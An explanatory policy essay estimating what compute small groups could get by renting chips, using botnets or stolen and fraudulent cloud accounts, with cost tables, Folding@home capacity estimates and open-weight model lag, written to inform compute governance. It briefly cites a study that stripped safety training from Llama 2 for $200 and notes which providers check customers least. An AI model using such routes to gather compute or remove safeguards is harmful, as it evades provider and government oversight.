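# Botnets, hijacked cloud accounts and rented computing power: how small groups could obtain large-scale compute, and what governance can do about it

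## Computing power and the case for governing it

Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of arithmetic a computer can do in a given time, or the total amount a task uses. Large AI models need a great deal of it, so a government that knows who holds large numbers of AI chips, or can decide who gets them, has some control over who can build powerful models. Regulating AI in this way is called compute governance. Many proposals for it assume that only firms and states with visible data centres can gather compute in bulk. A small group might also do so for a limited time by renting chips, taking over other people's machines, or using cloud accounts that it has stolen or opened by fraud. Whether it could gather enough depends on the task, since the largest relevant tasks need tens of billions of times as much compute as the smallest.

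### Units, and the sum for one model

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine.

AI chips vary in speed, so analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the world stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The largest single sites held about 300,000 each, less than 2 percent of the total.

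Chips run below their peak speed on real work because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a chip achieves is called its utilisation, and in training it is often 30 to 40 percent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the case for compute governance, assumes 30 percent in its cost estimate.

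A simple rule puts the computation needed to train a language model at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. In the forward pass, when the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes twice as many, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, and gets 6 × 10^22 FLOP for its 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

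A larger example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of 2026. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gives it 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, however, which means that each token passes through only a part of the network, in this case 49 billion parameters. Those active parameters are the ones that count:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

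Ten thousand H100s would need about 28 days for this at 40 percent utilisation, or about 37 days at 30 percent. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give a figure 33 times too high and wrongly place the model above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. The true total is somewhat larger than 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP because the rule leaves out trial runs, the later stages of training and some of the arithmetic that long texts require.

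A developer can also do this calculation in reverse, working out the available FLOP from a fixed number of chips and days and then choosing a model to fit. Two South Korean models were sized this way. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of A.X K1 had 1,024 H200 chips for about 75 days. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so at 30 to 40 percent utilisation this comes to between 2 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. For the successor, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 70 days on 512 B200 chips. The budget was about the same with half as many chips, because a B200 has more than twice the H100's peak speed.

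Those 512 chips amount to less than a ten-thousandth of the world stock. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but it does not always require a giant data centre. Giant sites are used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which counted as a frontier run at the end of 2025 and is roughly 300 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

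### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The same rule applies, but the number of tokens is far smaller. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 million tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the original run. Even a little fine-tuning can change a model a good deal. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics chip and $200. Fine-tuning has no natural upper limit, though, and DeepSeek-AI's was much heavier. It first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, partly by reinforcement learning (in which the model practises on tasks and receives scores), and then merged the specialists into a single model.

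Inference is the running of a trained model to get answers. It needs only the forward pass, so it costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. At 40 percent utilisation one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, which gives these orders of size:

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run, end of 2025 | 3 × 10^27 | 2.1 billion |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro from scratch | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 million |
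| Training INTELLECT-1 from scratch | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 million tokens | 2.9 × 10^19 | 20 |
| Generating 1 million tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8 × 10^16 | 0.07 |

The last two rows understate the difficulty because they count only arithmetic. The chips' memory must hold the whole model, including the parameters that a given token does not use. A chip generating text also spends much of its time waiting for data from that memory, so its utilisation usually falls well below 40 percent. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports on a survey of the field by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The parameters of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. Another recommended minimum is eight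 of Nvidia's much larger GB300s, with more for heavy traffic. Mozilla says such models are open, but most people who have them cannot run them.

Smaller models need less computing power but are less capable. On the scale Mozilla used, the best downloadable model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. This gap tends to close over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

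The compute a group needs also depends on how many copies of a model it runs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but they also find that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute, because providers run so many copies for so many users. By the arithmetic above, the compute that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro would generate about 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A group that wants one capable assistant therefore needs only modest compute, but running many thousands day and night would again require it in bulk.

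### Open-weight models

A small group can avoid the training expense shown in the table by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are both open-weight. Such a model takes millions of chip-hours to train, yet anyone can download it and be only some months behind the most advanced models.

How many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were similar. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1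 came out 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.

Open models trail the frontier by rather more in cybersecurity, where a small group with bad intentions might do particular harm. Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

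*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison over 17 benchmarks, gives a less favourable estimate. Open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune models towards them, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Three to six months is a fair estimate of the lag in general ability in late 2026, though it may be slightly too low. It also compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and as Raschka notes, the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

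Even so, a model some months old can do a lot. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The people running the model did not have to train one, so a rule that applies only to large training runs would not have affected them.

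### The four properties

The case for governing compute starts with its link to AI capability. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so the most capable models have come from increasingly large installations. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make these installations easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

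Large-scale AI compute is detectable. A frontier cluster consists of tens of thousands of chips joined by fast links, and it needs its own supply of power and cooling. One cluster of 20,000 H100s at Amazon's cloud business draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Most buildings that house these clusters are visible in satellite images, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. It is harder for a regulator to know what happens inside, which depends on the owner's records.

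Compute is also excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, and whoever physically holds it can cut others off, if necessary by pulling out the cable. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and no one can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues briefly discuss hackers, who may get into someone's compute. They argue that an owner who detects the intrusion, for instance by monitoring energy use, can easily expel them.

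Compute can be quantified by counting chips and checking their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In early 2024, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chip design. A government that can influence a few companies can therefore influence nearly the whole supply.

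These properties, the authors argue, would let governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer chips towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless projects. They recommend that regulators leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. This small share makes narrow regulation possible, but the scheme would also deliberately exclude nearly every chip in the world.

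They wrote that compute would be harder to detect if training across many sites or on lower-grade chips became more practical, in which case governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance. They called massively decentralised training, in which machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet connections, "currently technically infeasible". But they also saw no basic obstacle to linking large numbers of gaming chips, and they thought the loss of efficiency might not deter a determined actor. By December 2025 Epoch AI judged decentralised training likely to be feasible even at frontier scale, but doubted that anyone outside the large companies would gather enough compute for it within the decade.

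Another weakness is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability each year, even as the best models require more. Sastry and colleagues reply that the importance of this depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute capability. If the worry is about whoever is ahead, compute governance remains effective because the leaders will still need enormous clusters, but it becomes less effective every year if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in anybody's hands. A small group with a downloaded model is an example of the danger from absolute capability.

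### Three routes to compute

A group without its own data centre can lawfully rent computing power, as most AI developers do. Regulators can still find and count the chips, and the supply chain is as concentrated as before, but regulators may not be able to detect who is renting the chips or for what purpose. A provider can exclude only those customers it has reason to refuse. Computing power is also slightly harder to quantify, since each provider's records cover only what that provider has sold. Sastry and colleagues therefore favour customer identification for large purchases, which would require providers to verify who the buyer is, as banks already must.

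Hijacked machines weaken all four properties at once. A botnet has no dedicated building, power contract or chip order. Its machines were sold long ago as ordinary computers, so controls on AI chip sales do not apply to them, and nobody tracks their combined computing power. Exclusion still works, but only one owner at a time, and the earlier reassurance about expelling intruders is much weaker when the intrusion is spread over thousands of households where no one monitors energy use. However, the same reliance on scattered, ordinary computers makes a botnet poorly suited to AI, because the chips are slow, have little memory and are linked by home internet connections. Epoch AI gives about 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed, far too little for the usual methods of training a large model.

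Stolen or fraudulent cloud accounts give access to much better hardware, and they mainly weaken excludability. The provider has checked its customer, but someone else is using the account or the customer's details are false. From outside, the work looks like any other client's. However, the chips remain in a known data centre and the provider still meters their use, so sooner or later a bill goes unpaid or reaches someone who did not run up the charges. Once the provider notices, it can end access at once, as Sastry and colleagues assume. How much compute a thief obtains therefore depends largely on how long discovery takes. Some thieves can use a stolen login to run a closed model on the provider's own hardware at the victim's expense, without renting chips or waiting months for a comparable open-weight model.

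## Renting or buying the computing power for one training run

Money is the main limit on a group that rents its chips lawfully. A run of 10^24 FLOP makes a good worked example, because it is large enough to produce a capable language model and still far below the frontier. It is about 17 times the compute behind INTELLECT-1 and a tenth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With H100s at 40 percent utilisation, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour each, the run needs

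10^24 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

or 325 chips working day and night for 90 days. At 30 percent utilisation it would need about 935,000 chip-hours, and the rental bills below would rise by a third.

### Rental prices in late 2026

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the rental price of an H100 GPU (graphics processing unit) in the last week of November as $2.95 an hour. At that price, 700,000 hours cost about $2.1 million.

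Newer chips would make this training run more expensive. A B200 has roughly 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would take only about 310,000 chip-hours, but at $9.52 an hour it would cost $2.9 million. The H200 rents for $6.88 an hour and does arithmetic no faster than the H100. It has more memory, but that probably matters more to customers who run big models than to a group trying to limit the cost of a training run. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a team able to train mostly in 8-bit could cut its bill by up to half.

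The large general-purpose clouds charge more. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged $5.19 an hour for short reservations of an H100 in its US regions from July 2026, according to its price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. By October the rate was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the consultancy keeps up to date. The same run would cost $4.2 million on AWS.

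These prices follow a sharp reversal. One-year H100 contracts fell from between $2.65 and $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year price then rose 40 percent by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), though most people in the business had expected it to keep falling as faster chips arrived. Demand for AI agents and open-weight models had grown faster than supply, while a memory shortage had raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay their clusters. By March, providers had also sold out of H100s for rent on demand, meaning by the hour without a contract.

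Rents rose far more for chips newer than the H100. Between January and October 2026, rents climbed 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Amazon raised its reservation prices for AI GPUs by about 20 percent on 1 July, its second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). A worked example on Amazon's page puts its H100 price in March 2025 at $3.93 an hour, a third less than in October 2026.

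Prices also vary from month to month. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month before, which adds some $400,000 to the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP. By December some of the pressure on prices had eased. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 percent in November. It also quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips on a large scale, as seeing lower prices for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and higher prices for large blocks with fast networks. A small group's training run uses fewer than 5,000 chips but needs a fast network, so the group benefits only partly from the lower prices.

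### Buying the chips instead

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000. The chip is useless without a server around it and a network to join the servers, so Rahman multiplies by 1.64 for the first and by 1.23 for the second, factors adapted from earlier work by Cottier and colleagues:

$25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $50,400 per chip

For 325 chips, that comes to $16.4 million. Asking prices in 2026 support the estimate. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price series puts the median new eight-chip H100 server at $324,438, or $40,555 a chip, close to the $41,000 that Rahman's first factor gives. The most expensive new H100 server is listed at 1.7 times the price of the cheapest.

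The break-even point is the purchase cost divided by the hourly rent. At $2.95 an hour, that is about 17,100 hours, or 23 months of continuous use. At Amazon's $5.97, it is about 8,400 hours, just under a year. A 90-day run uses each chip for only 2,160 hours. Electricity raises the break-even point slightly. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs the owner about 12 cents an hour per chip and adds about 750 hours to the 17,100.

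An owner can sell the machines afterwards. Refurbished H100 servers cost $30,750 a chip according to Hashrate Index, so a group that bought new and sold at that price after 90 days would lose about $9,800 a chip, plus what it spent on the network and power. Renting for the same 90 days costs $6,400 a chip at $2.95 an hour and $12,900 at Amazon's price of $5.97. Renting is therefore cheaper at the lower price even if resale goes smoothly, and at Amazon's price the two options cost close to the same.

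The balance shifts towards buying for the newest chips. A B300 server costs $68,035 per chip, or about $84,000 with the network added, and each chip rents for $10.85 an hour. Renting a chip for about 7,700 hours, or just under eleven months, therefore costs as much as buying it. At such rents, a firm that expects to train and serve models for years has good reason to buy if it can get the servers, but a group that wants only one model does not.

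Buying becomes more attractive if the group is patient. Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10^24 FLOP runs 32 H100s, in two groups of 16, in 8-bit arithmetic for up to 740 days. The hardware costs $1.6 million, and renting 32 chips for that long would cost about $1.7 million, so over two years buying and renting cost almost the same. Most developers could not wait that long, because a model that takes two years to train is likely to be out of date when it is finished.

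The table repeats the sums for other sizes of run, always with H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rent at $2.95 | Rent at $5.97 | Chips to finish in 90 days | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $210,000 | $420,000 | 33 | $1.7 million |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million | $4.2 million | 325 | $16 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $21 million | $42 million | 3,250 | $164 million |
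| 10^26 | 70 million | $210 million | $420 million | 32,500 | $1.6 billion |

For comparison, Rahman lists an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023. Renting H100s for that run would cost about $43 million.

### What the hourly price leaves out

These figures are based on renting 325 linked chips for exactly 90 days. SemiAnalysis found that most large specialist providers prefer to rent out their chips for at least a year, and typically want a quarter of the price upfront on contracts of three months or more. Longer contracts have lower hourly prices. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that publishes prices for computing power, puts the H100's one-year price at 86 percent of its one-month price. If that discount applied to the hourly price of $2.95 per chip, 325 chips for a year would cost $7.2 million, more than three times the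 price of the 90 days the group needs. The group could instead rent 80 chips and train for the whole year, which would cost about $1.8 million. It could not easily sign for a year and leave early, because contracts commonly include termination fees, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

Amazon's reservations don't require the long commitment. A customer can book up to 64 machines, normally with eight chips each, for as long as six months and up to eight weeks ahead, according to AWS (2026). Amazon places the machines close together on a fast network. The largest block of H100s, 512 chips, would perform 10^24 FLOP in 57 days and could perform about 3 × 10^24 in six months. But the customer pays the whole reservation fee when booking, so a group needs the $4.2 million before it begins.

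A new customer may also have to wait for approval. Large cloud providers give new accounts a low quota for their best chips, often zero, and raise it on request once they know something about the customer. Quotas reserve scarce chips for customers who will use them and limit losses from fraudulent accounts.

For a time, linked clusters were almost impossible to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Supply has since loosened. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a Chinese-language report from December, describes AI companies that had rented too much computing power and were reselling the surplus. It adds that most of the data behind the price indexes comes from specialist clouds, so the indexes may not reflect conditions at the largest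 providers.

At 10^26 FLOP, the table's rental figures are mostly theoretical. According to SemiAnalysis, contracts for tens of thousands of chips run for four or five years, and AI laboratories sign them for clusters drawing 50 or 100 megawatts. But there are exceptions, and Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was looking for a tenant for about 50,000 H200s in late 2026, at around $5 per chip-hour. That cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months for $350 million. The previous tenant was Anthropic, and a landlord with one cluster of that size to rent out will know who is renting it.

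Chips also break down. Rahman cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP should have about 14 failures, one every six or seven days. After each failure, the team must go back to its last saved copy and repeat the work done since, which is a nuisance at this size. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have about 1,400 failures, one every hour and a half, so recovery would have to be automatic.

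Human mistakes probably waste more. A team has to test its data and settings on smaller models first, and a badly chosen setting can ruin a run after weeks of paid time. Storage is cheap by comparison. A saved copy of a 90-billion-parameter model partway through training takes between one and two terabytes, and storing fifty of them for three months would cost a few thousand dollars at ordinary cloud prices. Staff can cost more than the chips. Five engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year would cost $750,000 over six months, about a third of the rent for 10^24 FLOP and more than three times the rent for 10^23. A group of volunteers avoids this expense but still has to find people who can do the work.

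### Large clouds, specialists and marketplaces

Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge the most. Microsoft's H100s cost $6.98 an hour in IntuitionLabs' comparison. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found rates of up to $12.29 for eight-chip machines at the most expensive of the large clouds. Customers get a reliable network in return and, at Amazon, can reserve hundreds of linked chips for a short period. Opening an account usually takes little more than contact details and a payment card. The providers check customers more closely when they request a higher quota, which anyone who wants several hundred H100s will need.

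Specialist clouds ("neoclouds") such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out little besides AI chips. In mid-October 2026 their customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to an index of completed rentals reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53. The two figures rest on different methods, but the gap is consistent with large customers negotiating prices. Specialists can supply anything from one machine to tens of thousands of chips. Customers who want a few machines on demand can often sign up much as they would at a large cloud. Those who want hundreds of chips for months negotiate a contract, and the provider will want to know whether an unfamiliar company can pay.

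Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash match renters with the owners of idle machines. They are the cheapest option, with H100s from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai. Narahari puts the price below $2 for interruptible rentals, which the owner can take back at short notice, but writes for Akash and so has an interest in the comparison. Marketplaces also tend to ask customers the fewest questions, since customers pay in advance and each rental is small. At $1.49 an hour, 700,000 chip-hours would cost just over $1 million, but a marketplace usually cannot supply them in a form that suits training. Its machines typically hold up to eight chips each and belong to different owners in different places, so a group would have to connect them over the internet. Marketplaces work much better for fine-tuning a small model or running many separate copies of one.

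These checks mainly protect the provider's income and are separate from the legal identity rules that governments have begun to write. They do, however, subject larger orders to more scrutiny. A group renting eight chips may order entirely through a web page, whereas one renting 325 linked chips for three months will almost certainly deal with a salesperson.

### What three budgets could rent

The next table shows how much computing power different budgets would buy. The second column is for a group that spends its whole budget on H100s at $2.95 an hour. The third is for a group that sets aside half for trial runs, failures, storage and staff, a rough but more realistic allowance. Spending the whole budget at Amazon's price would buy almost exactly the amounts in the third column.

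| Budget | Largest run, all spent on chips (FLOP) | Largest run, half kept back (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days, half kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 8 |
| $1 million | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 78 |
| $10 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 785 |

With $100,000, a group could not quite match the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. With $1 million, it could manage 10^23 FLOP with room for mistakes, but would fall well short of 10^24. A budget of $10 million would comfortably cover 10^24 FLOP and a training run about the size of South Korea's A.X K1, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose chip-hours alone would cost about $20 million. Training in 8-bit would at best cut the cost of 10^25 FLOP to just over $10 million, leaving no money for anything else. If the group bought chips instead of renting them, $10 million would get it only about 200 H100s, which could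 perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

Even the smallest budget is enough to fine-tune and run a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 million tokens takes 20 chip-hours of arithmetic, which cost about $60, although the group would have to rent many chips at once to hold the model in memory. It could rent 64 H100s for three weeks for $100,000. Ornn puts the cost of generating a million tokens with a smaller open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 64 cents on rented H100s under ordinary load. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for about 156 billion tokens.

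## Folding@home and how much a botnet could compute

A group that cannot afford to rent computing power might use other people's computers instead. Criminals do this with botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely. Botnet researchers mostly count the machines and track what the operators do with them, and seldom estimate how much computing the machines could do. Folding@home, a lawful project in which volunteers lend their home computers to simulate proteins, provides better evidence of that capacity. A botnet of the same size would probably compute less, because the volunteers often owned good graphics cards and left their machines running on purpose.

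### How Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Folding@home started in October 2000. Its servers cut a long simulation into small pieces called work units. A volunteer's computer downloads one, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. According to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), the project had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic. It then turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus, and in less than three months it had over a million devices.

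Folding@home's own statistics for 25 March 2020, reproduced in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020), list 594,000 processors with 4.6 million cores in total and about 436,000 graphics cards. Nine in ten of the cards were in Windows machines. The processors and cards together provided 1.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By 12 April the figure was 2.43 × 10^18, and the next day the project announced that it was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined, according to *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (Windows Central, 2020). If the mix of hardware had stayed the same since March, the April figure would imply about 680,000 graphics cards and 7 million processor cores.

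That number overstates the computing power in two ways. First, 2.43 × 10^18 is an "x86" figure. Folding@home's *FLOPS* page distinguishes "native" operations, which the hardware performs, from "x86" operations, an estimate of how many an ordinary PC processor would need for the same job. A graphics card can compute an exponential or a square root in one native operation, but these count as 20 and 15 x86 operations respectively. Most of the code consists of additions and multiplications, which count the same either way, so the x86 total is about twice the native one. Four days earlier, users in the forum thread *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (TomJohnson, 2020) were discussing a total of 2.36 × 10^18, and one of them pointed out that only 1.18 × 10^18 was native.

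The April total also included computers that had dropped out weeks before, because the project counted a device as "active" if it had returned any work in the previous 50 days. The project may have counted some computers more than once. In the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, a volunteer with one PC reported that the statistics showed 13 active clients under his name, apparently because he restarted the program by hand each time he rebooted.

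Zimmerman and colleagues, who include the project's director, used a stricter method for their paper. They counted only devices that took part within a three-day window, about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, and assumed a low speed for each. This gave a peak of 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, again in x86 terms. They also give the native speeds they assumed, 1.672 × 10^12 FLOP/s per card and 1.27 × 10^10 per core, so the native peak is easy to work out:

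280,000 × (1.672 × 10^12) + 4,800,000 × (1.27 × 10^10) ≈ 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The graphics cards supply almost nine tenths of it.

In the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)*, one user took the public statistic for the combined capacity of every recent client, while a site administrator replied that the estimate started from completed work units. The arithmetic favours the first reading, because multiplying the number of devices in the March table by the per-device speeds in the paper reproduces both published totals to within 3 percent. The statistic is therefore essentially the number of devices times an assumed speed. The administrator may still be right that those speeds originally came from completed work.

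Much of Folding@home's capacity sat idle. *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* reports that the network grew faster than scientists could prepare simulations for it. One forum user estimated that the servers were handing out about 130,000 work units an hour when the machines could have handled 400,000 or more. Many volunteers later left, and by the end of October 2025 the project was down to about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in x86 terms, a hundredth of its peak.

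### What the peak would be worth as a training run

Epoch AI uses Folding@home to judge how large a training run scattered machines might support. It takes the headline rate and multiplies by 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

(2.43 × 10^18) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the estimate for GPT-4 and is twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI offers the figure as a reference point for how far decentralised projects could grow, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough for that purpose. The figure is too high as a forecast of what such a network could do.

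Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the right count is the native one, which gives no extra credit for exponentials and square roots. Using the three-day window instead of the 50-day one roughly halves the figure again.

| How the rate is counted | FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure (x86, 50-day window) | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
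| The same in native operations | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Native, three-day window, low assumed speeds | 5.3 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| The same at 30 percent utilisation | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The estimate in the last row may be too low. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, has a native peak of 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, three times the speed they assumed for the average card. Their figure therefore already makes some allowance for cards that are older or run below their peak, and a further cut to 30 percent may count the same loss twice. The estimate could also be too high, because a device could qualify for the three-day count by working for only part of that time, and because the total assumes that a million people would stay enthusiastic for over three months. A total between 1 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP seems reasonable, which is at most a quarter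 of Epoch AI's figure.

All of this assumes that the task can be divided as easily as protein simulation. Folding@home's machines contact the servers only to collect and return work units, and they never need to communicate with each other. Machines training a model together have to combine their results frequently. Developers have found ways to do this over home internet connections, but these methods require more computation. Epoch AI extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation to get the same result.

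Even 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s is modest by rental-market standards. About 1,300 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would deliver as much, and renting them for 100 days at $2.95 an hour each would cost some $9.4 million. That is a lot of money for a small group, but it would buy enough computing power to match what Epoch AI describes as the largest collaborative computing project to date.

### The old comparison with supercomputers

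Security writers have long claimed that a large botnet outperforms the fastest supercomputer. In August 2007, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann made an early version of this claim in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, a message to a cryptography mailing list about Storm, then the best-known botnet. Estimates of Storm's size ranged from 1 to 10 million machines. Gutmann took the specifications of a typical home PC from a survey of video-game players and concluded that Storm easily outperformed BlueGene/L, the top-ranked supercomputer, which had about 128,000 processor cores. The press repeated the claim within days, for instance in InformationWeek's *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers*. Botezatu's *Virtual Entities Spreading Real Troubles* later extended it to any "medium- or large-sized botnet", when he put the supercomputer record at 10^15 FLOP/s sustained.

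Folding@home's records can be used to check the 2007 claim. *N-Body Simulations on GPUs* (2007) reports that the project had more than 150,000 volunteered Windows PCs, together producing 1.45 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

That is just under 10^9 FLOP/s per machine. At that rate, a million infected PCs would have performed about 10^15 FLOP/s, more than three times BlueGene/L's 2.8 × 10^14, and about 290,000 would have matched it. Gutmann's claim was therefore right in raw arithmetic speed if Storm was anywhere near as big as people said.

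It probably was not, at least not for long. Holz and colleagues measured Storm from inside its network in the following months and found between about 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at any one time. By then a Microsoft clean-up tool had removed many of the infections. Forty thousand such PCs would have reached about a seventh of BlueGene/L's speed.

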